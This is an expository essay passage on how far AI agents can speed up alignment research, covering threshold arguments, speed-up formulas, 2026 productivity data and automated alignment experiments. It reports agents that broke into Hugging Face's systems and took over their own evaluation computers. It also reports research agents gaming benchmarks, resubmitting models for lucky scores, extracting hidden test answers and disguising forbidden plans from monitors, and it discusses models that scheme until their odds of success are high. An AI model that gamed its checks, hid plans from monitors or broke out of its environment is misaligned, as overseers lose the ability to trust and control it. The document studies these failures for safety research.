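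Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, developed the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, and that the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. Similar worries are common even at AI companies. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has written that problems seem particularly likely when AI systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because they can then do many more things, including hiding what they do.

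Garriga-Alonso thinks developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers learn from a fallen bridge. He expects no single new model to gain a decisive advantage, because building one takes a lot of capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been extremely smooth. Leike likewise expects safeguards to change step by step along with the models.

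Smooth progress in ability doesn't guarantee smooth changes in behaviour, however. Suppose a scheming model would act against its developers only if it put its chance of success above 50%. Over four generations, its estimate rises from 20% to 35%, then 48%, then 60%. The first three generations behave perfectly, which misleads the developers, and the fourth acts against them, even though the last increase in the estimate was smaller than the first.

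AI systems with bad aims may not wait until they are strong enough to win. Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, argues in *My AI Opinions* that most AI systems should expect a newer model to replace them before they reach that point. Even a rational system might therefore act early despite poor odds, which would give people a warning. He puts the chance of a frightening, unmistakable warning before it is too late at 50%.

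*How hard a problem is alignment* questions another part of the threshold argument, the common assumption that controlling a smarter mind requires a trick it can't see through. The post agrees that people would lose a contest with a hostile superintelligence, and says they must prevent such a system from ever existing. But it argues that people can shape a system's motives in ways the system understands, since a person can know exactly where a motive came from and still have it. This point is fair for a system that already has good motives, but it helps less if the training failed and nobody noticed.

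Both sides can cite the Hugging Face hack of 2026 as support. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over the computers running their own evaluation. OpenAI survived and could learn from the incident, as Garriga-Alonso would expect. Christiano says that humanity could find it hard to recover from a similar incident with a much more capable model. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks that many people doubt this claim, and that it may be what most divides them from Christiano. How many second tries people get seems to depend on how capable the system is when it fails and on whether anyone notices. Christiano expects that in a rapid build-up, people probably would not notice until too late.

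Both sides predict that the next model will behave well, so good behaviour from it will not settle the argument. Successful forecasts would be better evidence for small steps. Researchers would predict how a training method will turn out on a more capable model, test the result with checks not used to develop the method, and be right for several generations of models. They could do this on "model organisms", which are models built to have known faults, so that they can find out whether they were right. Hubinger thinks such models are nearly ready for studying training on long tasks, where a run of good results would be the strongest evidence.

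The threshold view would be more plausible if a method worked for several generations of models and then failed at the same time as several others, especially if ordinary tests still gave good results and only probes of the model's internal activity revealed the failure. It would be less plausible if methods failed one at a time, with plenty of warning. However, the clearest evidence for a threshold might come from a system that people could no longer stop, and a hurried team has little time to watch several generations before relying on the pattern.

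### Work that waits on an insight

Olah places P versus NP above Apollo on the difficulty scale, even though it has taken far fewer person-years. The United States could reach the Moon by hiring hundreds of thousands of people, but nobody knows how to get a proof that way. *How hard a problem is alignment* treats the need for a new way of thinking, which money and staff do not reliably produce, as the real difference between the two.

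Much alignment work looks like the Apollo kind, where more labour will produce more test environments, audits and repaired faults. According to the post, AI safety will probably resemble air or nuclear safety, where engineers add layers of protection until the result is safe enough. But the post also says the field may be missing a body of knowledge, as aircraft designers would have been without aerodynamics. The field may, for example, lack a way to judge training when nobody can check the results.

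In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares says he is pessimistic largely because almost nobody works on the parts of alignment he considers central, such as how to aim a powerful system at any chosen goal. He denies that his pessimism comes from the problem being extraordinarily hard in purely technical terms. If he is right, expanding the current research programme a hundredfold would mostly produce more work on the wrong questions.

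A rough formula shows what this means for time. If the remaining labour is *W* person-years, the team does *R* person-years of work each year, and it must first wait *D* years for an insight, the total time is

*T = D + W/R*.

Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* implies that about 600 people were working full-time on catastrophic AI risks in 2025. A workforce of that size would take about 67 years to complete 40,000 person-years of labour, while AI labour equal to 80,000 researchers would take six months. But extra labour shortens *D* only if it also brings the insight sooner.

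Suppose the insight is equally likely to come at any moment, and takes ten years on average. The chance of having it within *t* years is then 1 − *e*^(−*t*/10), which is 95% for a field with thirty years and about 5% for a team with six months. If AI help made insights come ten times as often, the team's chance would rise to 39%. To have a 90% chance, the team would need insights to come about 46 times as often. The ten-year average is invented, but if the average is much longer than the team's deadline, the team would need luck to have an insight that a field with more time could wait for.

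Leike thinks quantity can make up for some of what the models lack in judgement. They could try many ideas, including ones a researcher with better taste would skip, and then repeat the most interesting results many times. Trying many ideas would help if the missing insight is among them and somebody could recognise it. Leike adds that decisions of taste take up only a very small fraction of his colleagues' research time. That is not very reassuring, because a decision that takes an hour can determine how useful the next year of work is.

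In a related argument, Alexander argues that the least capable AI that could solve alignment might be no smarter than the best human researchers. A company could run millions of copies for what would feel to them like centuries, and that many top researchers would probably succeed in that time. He also gives the main objection, that alignment may be unusually philosophical and therefore unlike the measurable, profitable tasks that companies train their systems on. He puts the chance of catastrophe about 20 percentage points lower if a really good team has years and plenty of computing power than if a company rushes a mediocre team.

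A hurried team might not know which kind of problem it has, because audits would improve and known faults would disappear whether or not an essential idea was missing. Hubinger supports automating alignment research but wants people to work on the hard parts themselves first. Otherwise they won't know what the automated researcher should do or be able to judge its work, and in a race the automated researcher may not have time to solve everything at the end.

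## How much AI help speeds up the research

A team in a hurry cares about the research speed-up, which is how many times faster the whole research programme moves with AI help than without it. If an AI system works a hundred times faster than a person, the research speed-up will be less than a hundred, because some of the work still has to wait for people, computers or experiments.

### A formula for partial help

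The speed-up depends on two quantities. The share of the work that AI accelerates, *f*, is the fraction of the programme's time that this work would take without AI. The other quantity, *s*, is how many times faster AI makes that share. If the tasks follow one another, then

*speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)*.

If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor of *s*, that part takes *f*/*s* of the original total time. The remaining 1 − *f* takes as long as before, so the research now takes 1 − *f* + *f*/*s* of that time.

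Suppose, for illustration, that a team would need ten years to solve its alignment problem without AI. If AI makes 90% of the work 20 times faster, that part takes about five months and the other 10% still takes a year, so the team needs about 17 months. If AI speeds up only 80% of the work by the same factor, the team needs about 29 months.

| Share of the ten years' work that AI accelerates | Time needed if that share goes 20 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
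|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3 years | 5.1 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 2.4 years | 2.1 years | 2 years |
| 90% | 17 months | 13 months | 12 months |
| 97.5% | 9 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 99% | 7 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

A team that already has fast AI often gains more by using it for more of the work than by making it faster. If AI does its share of the work at 20 times the speed, raising that share from 80% to 90% saves almost a year. With the share at 90%, raising the speed from 20 to 100 times saves about four months.

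To finish ten years of work in three months, the team needs a 40-fold speed-up. However fast the AI is, it must accelerate at least 97.5% of the work, because the other 2.5% takes three months by itself. If AI accelerates 99% of the work, it must make that part 66 times faster. If AI made all the work 20 times faster, the team would still need six months.

Real teams do some work in parallel, such as reading last week's results while the next experiments run. If the slow and fast work overlapped perfectly, the team in the first example would need 12 months instead of 17. But overlap cannot bring the total below the time the slow work takes by itself, so the 97.5% requirement still holds.

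### What stays slow

Training a large model can take months, and a faster AI assistant does not speed up the chips. The agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* avoided most of this delay because they worked mainly on small models, which they trained for about 30 minutes at a time on a single chip. Researchers let similar agents run for a week on much larger models. Questions that can be answered only by training a new frontier model would take longer still.

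Some experiments also have to run one after another, because each design depends on the previous result. If a team needs a hundred such experiments and each takes two days, the series takes 200 days. A million copies of the AI could run other series at the same time, but they could not finish this one sooner.

Automated researchers might also lack the computing power to run many other series of experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Automated researchers would compete for those chips with each other and with everyone else at the company. This would matter less if extra thinking could replace extra experiments, but the one attempt the paper cites to measure this was inconclusive.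 As a cheap substitute for a proper trial, the paper suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

The speed of human work also limits how much AI help can speed up research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code became the constraint inside Anthropic as Claude wrote more of it. The company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, the formula above. Anthropic still expects large gains if people keep control of the work's direction. The Decoder describes a scenario in which the company imagines 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, though human review would still be a bottleneck.

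Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. A team that divided work this way would still have to wait for its people to decide what to do next, even if nobody read the code.

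### Choosing better experiments

The slow part need not stay the same size. A researcher with better judgement might reach the same answer with half as many experiments, or see that a small model will do instead of a large one. AI could therefore save time on training runs without making any individual run faster. If it reduces the slow part by a factor of *r*, the formula becomes

*speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f)/r + f/s)*.

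In the example with *f* = 0.9 and *s* = 20, halving the slow part reduces the total from 17 months to about 11, which is still far from the three-month target. Even if AI made its 90% of the work 100 times faster, better choices would have to shrink the remaining 10% to about a sixth of its original size to reach that target.

Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at such choices. Anthropic compared research decisions made by humans and by Claude Code. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, while the Claude models released in 2025 did so 50% of the time. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to run fewer experiments, but it doesn't give a value for *r*, because a win rate doesn't measure how much time each decision saves. A model that loses most comparisons could still find the one experiment that saves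 a year, while a model could win most of them by choosing only slightly better settings.

Alignment also limits how far a team can shrink or skip experiments. If a dangerous trait appears only in large models, many clever experiments on small ones may miss it. The team would have to trust the AI's advice about which experiments to skip, and the skipped experiments would produce no results to show that the advice was wrong.

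### What companies measured in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing code by hand to using agents that write and edit whole files. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Staff surveyed for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, estimated their own productivity gain at about four times. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite both figures, think the staff's estimate is very likely too high.

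Anthropic's measures of overall progress are much lower. Its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5 found the model "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, and below its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. The company's September 2026 system card likewise found no sustained twofold acceleration. These findings are compatible with an eightfold increase in code. Making coding alone eight times faster would double the speed of the whole programme only if coding had originally taken up at least 57% of the work. The number of lines may also overstate the increase in useful code.

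Anthropic also reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The increase shows how quickly the division of labour is changing, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If AI sped up only the 26% that Claude leads, research could go at most about 1.35 times as fast, even if Claude did its share instantly. Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the real limit is higher.

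OpenAI made a similar claim the same month in *Research acceleration* (2026). It said that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people setting the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The delay may be minor if a person only has to answer one question, but serious if the agent waits overnight for the answer.

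Staff surveys are hard to interpret. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI research is fully automated. Technical workers in METR's own 2026 survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, but these self-reports have the same weakness.

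*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. It uses company records, which don't depend on developers' impressions of their own productivity. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

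Not all of that increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, adjusting for company-wide changes each month. Their main estimate is that the tools increased output 1.46-fold. Starting to use them gave an immediate gain of about 12%, and the rest came as developers used them more. The true effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two alternative methods gave smaller estimates of the average gain, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

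The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests across the company rose 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review expanded to cover about 84% of pull requests by the end.

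The company thus kept much of its gain by accepting less human review. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. That is reassuring for ordinary software, although He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many kinds of defect. A team that suspects its assistants of sabotage has much more reason to insist on human review, so it may have to accept a smaller speed-up. Reviewing AI-written code may also take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

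### Whether the gains feed on themselves

All these figures describe the help available at one time. AI that speeds up AI research also makes the next, more useful AI arrive sooner, so *f* and *s* could rise during the project. Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether this feedback loop is strong enough to produce what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if nobody adds people or computing power.

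Their condition multiplies three numbers:

- how strongly algorithms improve when research effort grows;
- how strongly research effort grows when models become more capable;
- how strongly capability grows when algorithms improve.

If the product is greater than one, progress accelerates by itself. If it is less than one, the loop still helps, but each round of improvement adds proportionally less, and progress slows unless somebody supplies more people or chips.

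They set the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and put the third number at about 6.5. The second number then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

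Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is correct, each point corresponds to a gain of about 9%, since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09. If the true gain was only twofold, each point corresponds to about 4%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun, but that the gain per point seems to be rising.

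The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which would put Anthropic's reported gain above it. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithms are not keeping pace, the threshold is higher than 15%. Cunningham and colleagues add that gains may come in spurts, as AI quickly improves the parts of the process that suit it and progress then slows until the other parts catch up.

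### Capability may speed up more than alignment

Capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, could leave alignment further behind because its results are easier to measure. A researcher with an idea for training a model more efficiently can try it and see whether the model predicts text better for the same computing power. Later the company can see whether customers pay for the product. If the idea fails, the company can usually try another. An alignment researcher may want to know whether a model will behave well in situations that nobody can check, and no score measures that directly.

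Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking whether an idea works takes few resources. For example, checking takes far more for a new model architecture than for a change that makes a trained model run more efficiently. They discuss only the building of AI systems, but the same reasoning suggests that AI will help much more with fixing a fault that has a good benchmark than with deciding whether a system has hidden goals.

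If AI made 90% of capability research but only 60% of alignment research 20 times faster, capability research overall would move 6.9 times faster and alignment research 2.3 times faster. The gap can therefore be large even when the same assistant works equally fast in both fields. The 90% and 60% shares are invented, and none of the figures that companies published in 2026 separates the two fields.

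One reply is that much of alignment research is also easy to score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents reduced ten known faults and cost about $4 an hour each to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Such small experiments also need fewer chips than training a new frontier model. For this work, *f* could be at least as high in alignment as in capability. The same paper contrasts these faults with hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If those tasks are a large part of the remaining work, rapid progress on measurable faults won't shorten the whole programme much.

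Capability research also takes plenty of judgement, such as interpreting confusing results, choosing between research directions and noticing when a benchmark no longer measures anything useful. A model that flatters its users or cheats on tests is a nuisance there too, so companies have a commercial reason to make AI reliable at work that is hard to score. Alignment researchers could then use the improved models. But a company can often tolerate an unreliable assistant if bad products fail visibly and it can try again, whereas an alignment team may not get a second try. The improvements might also arrive only after AI has sped up the easily scored parts of capability research.

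Instead of waiting for companies to solve this, alignment researchers could have AI agents run many experiments on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people, often with AI help, judge work too hard for them to judge unaided. If the methods improve, AI can safely take on more of the remaining work, which raises *f*. This seems the most promising reply because it uses the kind of research AI speeds up most to help with the kind it speeds up least. Its weakness is that researchers learn most from such experiments when they know the right answer, and nobody knows the right answer to some of the more philosophical questions about alignment.

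A developer could also stop its own capability work and put everything into alignment, but a rival's capability research might still advance faster than the developer's alignment research. Suppose the rival is behind by an amount of progress that would take six months without AI. If AI makes the rival's capability research 6.9 times faster, the rival catches up in less than a month. In that time, the developer's alignment team, working at 2.3 times normal speed, completes about two months' worth of ordinary work. The rival's AI would probably be weaker, since the rival is behind. If that AI accelerated only half of the rival's research, catching up would take about three months, and the alignment team would complete about seven months' worth of work.

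## What AI researchers have achieved so far

How much AI help speeds up alignment research depends on which parts of the work AI agents can do. In 2026 researchers began to test this by giving agents real research problems and comparing the results with human work. The experiments ranged from tightly defined tasks, where people supplied a score and the agents only had to raise it, to one open-ended task, where the agents received a research question and had to work out what evidence would answer it.

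### Ten faults with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran the largest experiment during a research fellowship at Anthropic and published it in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They also released it as a paper with a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which limits the claim to failures that researchers can already measure.

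Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten faults out of small open models, one fault at a time. For each fault, the researchers chose a model that showed it clearly, three to five benchmarks for the agents to raise its scores on, and a test hidden from the agents.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Repeated pushback over several turns |
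| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise | An unfamiliar family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is reading | A model using tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | Unfamiliar text games |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when pressured | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checking summaries against their sources |
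| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes about them | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Cases under a different privacy law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | Text games that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

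Four agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods. Five automated researchers then worked on the fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, a researcher did the following:

1. It read the survey and the results so far, searched the web again, and ranked a few possible methods.
2. It wrote a short paper about its first choice. It had no results yet, so it could not make up a justification afterwards.
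3. It submitted its code to two AI monitors. One rejected code that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model, and the other rejected code that did not match the paper.
4. It trained the model for about 30 minutes.
5. It sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and posted the result where the other four researchers could read it and reuse the code.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

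*share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)*.

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls further than the ordinary average when a method does poorly on one benchmark. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, the ordinary average is 55% but the geometric mean is 32%. If it makes no progress on the third, the geometric mean is zero.

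According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The top method for each of the ten faults also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of those the agents had worked on, and the gains remained. The methods also mostly held up when tested with Petri, an open-source tool for automated auditing.

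These extra tests are needed because the main scores are biased upwards. Each winner was the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of its lead was probably luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of five points, the winner would still look about 13 points better than it was.

For two of the faults, Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from different parts of the ranking. On its ten-point scale, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4, and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking, and further gains on the benchmarks brought little or no improvement in the audit. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each fault, so this evidence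 is suggestive at best.

Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. But each of these tests had only 200 or 300 questions, so the check could miss a drop of more than ten points. All ten reported methods passed, even though they all made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

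### The comparison with human researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

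The human researchers submitted a written proposal, which Chen and colleagues turned into code and scored. The researchers could not see the result and try again, while the agents could do so about 150 times. Chen and colleagues say they therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison between humans and agents. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

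The size of the agents' advantage also depends on which humans they are compared with. One of Anthropic's charts shows the agents closing 85% of the gap for deception and the humans closing 20%, but the human figure is the average for six researchers. Anthropic says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead. The main idea of both methods was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

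The agents did about as well in 30 runs that began from a human proposal as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. They still drew on human ideas in every run, since each began with a survey of published research. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed were versions of one published technique. The agents were very good at choosing, combining and tuning known methods, which is a large part of everyday alignment work.

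Some agents also cheated. After the runs, a monitor read all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, and Chen and colleagues report confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score through random error. Ten attempts used training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported method.

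The true number could be higher, since the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8 and could have missed some cases. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's plans to cheat still tend to appear in its reasoning, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In the main experiment, a strong model repaired much weaker ones, but alignment bootstrapping needs weaker models to repair stronger ones. Chen and colleagues tried this once, in what they call an early study. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had saved before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Opus 4.8 scores 158.

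Sonnet 5's goal was to improve the model's results in Petri audits. Repairing one fault can make another worse, so it had to work on all ten together. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the faults, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it show more awareness of being tested. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method, which kept each trial quick and cheap.

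In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap between the early version's audit score and a perfect one. The released Opus 4.8, which has had all of Anthropic's alignment training, closes 72% of it. The winning solution needed only about 2,400 training examples, which Sonnet 5 built from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. The comparison favors Sonnet 5, though, because Anthropic's own training has to make a model behave well in general, not just remove these ten faults.

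This is the published experiment closest to the hurried team's task. A weaker model did the research on a model being developed as a real product, and the search took 60 hours. At that rate, a team with a two-month lead could run about two dozen such searches one after another. If alignment mostly consisted of removing faults that an audit can find, this result would strongly suggest that a small team could do it quickly.

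But the experiment leaves out much of what makes the team's task hard. People had already chosen the ten faults, which did not include scheming, and built a way to measure them. Chen and colleagues note that some faults have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to study. In such cases an agent has no score to improve, even if the fault becomes dangerous in the next model.

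Conditions were also fairly favorable for Sonnet 5. On the index, it was only two points behind the model it was repairing, an eighth of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. The early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment-related training, and nobody had reason to think it would resist more. The team also didn't have to worry much about Sonnet 5 sabotaging the work, whereas a real team might not be able to trust its assistant.

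The 65% score is a best-of-50 result from the same audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, so it could be too high for the same reason as the scores in the main experiment. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would normally want to do with a model like this. Hubinger worries most about this kind of training, if the tasks are long enough. Nobody asked Sonnet 5 for a safety assessment. A hurried team would have to decide whether a model that scored 65% was safe enough to align the next one, and would need more evidence than the score to do so.

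### Starting from one bad answer

A developer that finds a new fault may have only an example of it and no benchmark. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe an agent for this situation in *A3*, short for Automated Alignment Agent. They built it in another project of Anthropic's fellowship programme and released it in March.

A3 starts with a single example of bad behaviour. It guesses which features of the request caused the behaviour and which other requests might also cause it. For each guess, it writes 20 harmful requests and 20 similar-looking harmless ones, then tests the model on them. The harmless requests are meant to keep the model from learning to refuse or contradict everyone. A3 trains the model repeatedly on most of this material, changing the mix of examples and the training settings after each result. It keeps some of the least similar guesses for a final test.

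Zhang and colleagues tried A3 on sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks that combine several disguises in one request. Most of the tests used Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. On A3's own final test for sycophancy, the repaired model failed 5.3% of the time. On a sycophancy benchmark from other researchers, its failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests measure different things, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a team that had only A3's test would have thought the problem was almost solved.

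A3 did less well on another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which quickly lost its general abilities during the extra training. To prevent this, the agent devoted 85% of the training material to ordinary examples, and the rate of sycophantic answers fell by only a little over two percentage points. The caution was still justified, because when Zhang and colleagues trained Llama with the settings that had worked for Qwen, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%.

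A3 automates some of the work of measuring a fault by finding how far the fault extends and writing the test questions. A person or an auditing tool still has to notice the first bad answer, and people still have to describe what a good answer would be.

### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

In April, Anthropic reported on agents that had worked on an open research problem called weak-to-strong supervision. The aim is to train a strong model well when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes many mistakes. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future system that people cannot judge reliably. A good general solution would be a real advance in scalable oversight.

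Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

*gap recovered = (method's result − weak model's result) / (result with correct answers − weak model's result)*.

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if it trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap. The experiment used two small open models and a set of questions about which of two chat answers people preferred.

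Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's own summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gives the same figures.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The two humans tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent their own. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge made the final test part of the search. Still, these advantages seem unlikely to explain the whole difference between 23% and 97%. The agents found working methods in several directions that the researchers had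 expected to fail.

The results were more mixed when the researchers applied the methods to other tasks. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on programming problems, which was still twice the human result. Another leading method recovered 75% on mathematics but worsened performance on programming.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with the equipment that Anthropic uses to train its products. It improved the result by half a point, which was too little to distinguish from chance. According to the full report, this method had recovered 78% of the gap, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective, so nobody knows how the 97% method would have done. Wen and colleagues suspect their set-up was at fault, because they tried only one simple way of asking the model which answer was better. They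 also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were found on. This is a serious limitation for a hurried team, which would probably search on small models to save time.

The agents also found four ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- They noticed patterns in the data, for example that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct.
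- They trained the same method many times with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- They changed one answer at a time and watched the score, which told them the correct answers to the hidden test.
- On programming problems they ran the code to see whether it worked, and ignored the weak teacher altogether.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these ways of cheating, and when they tried to block them, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the offending entries, and the main experiment used the chat questions because they were harder to game. But these researchers could take their time looking for cheating, and their problem had known answers.

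The agents made much faster progress when people gave each of them a different starting point, even a vague one such as looking inside the model or changing the weight of some examples. Without these starting points, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans had. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating alignment research; safety study of a Chinese model; HiFloat4* (2026) that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role a human played.

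That seems to undervalue the people involved. They chose a problem with a measurable answer, built the datasets, removed patterns that would have made cheating easy, and caught the cheating that happened anyway. A few months later, Chen and colleagues' agents gained nothing from human starting points, but they still needed people for all of this other work.

### Questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without a score to optimize. The study involved two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and had not yet made them public. An agent received the central question of each paper, and the researchers who wrote that paper judged the agent's answer as they would any submission. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have found the answers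 online or learned them in training.

One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to tell when the data given to a model that works with tables differs from what should be expected. Only the first is closely related to alignment, but both required the agent to choose what to test and interpret the results.

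Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The reviewers scored the two papers 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") on a six-point scale.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The only technical problem they could not solve was a bug in the software that ran them. This was better than expected, since nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix. The reviewers also thought that the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own. The agent working on personalities produced a minor finding that interested the reviewers. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave much more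 widely, but this did not happen when the agent trained a model only on the style of such answers.

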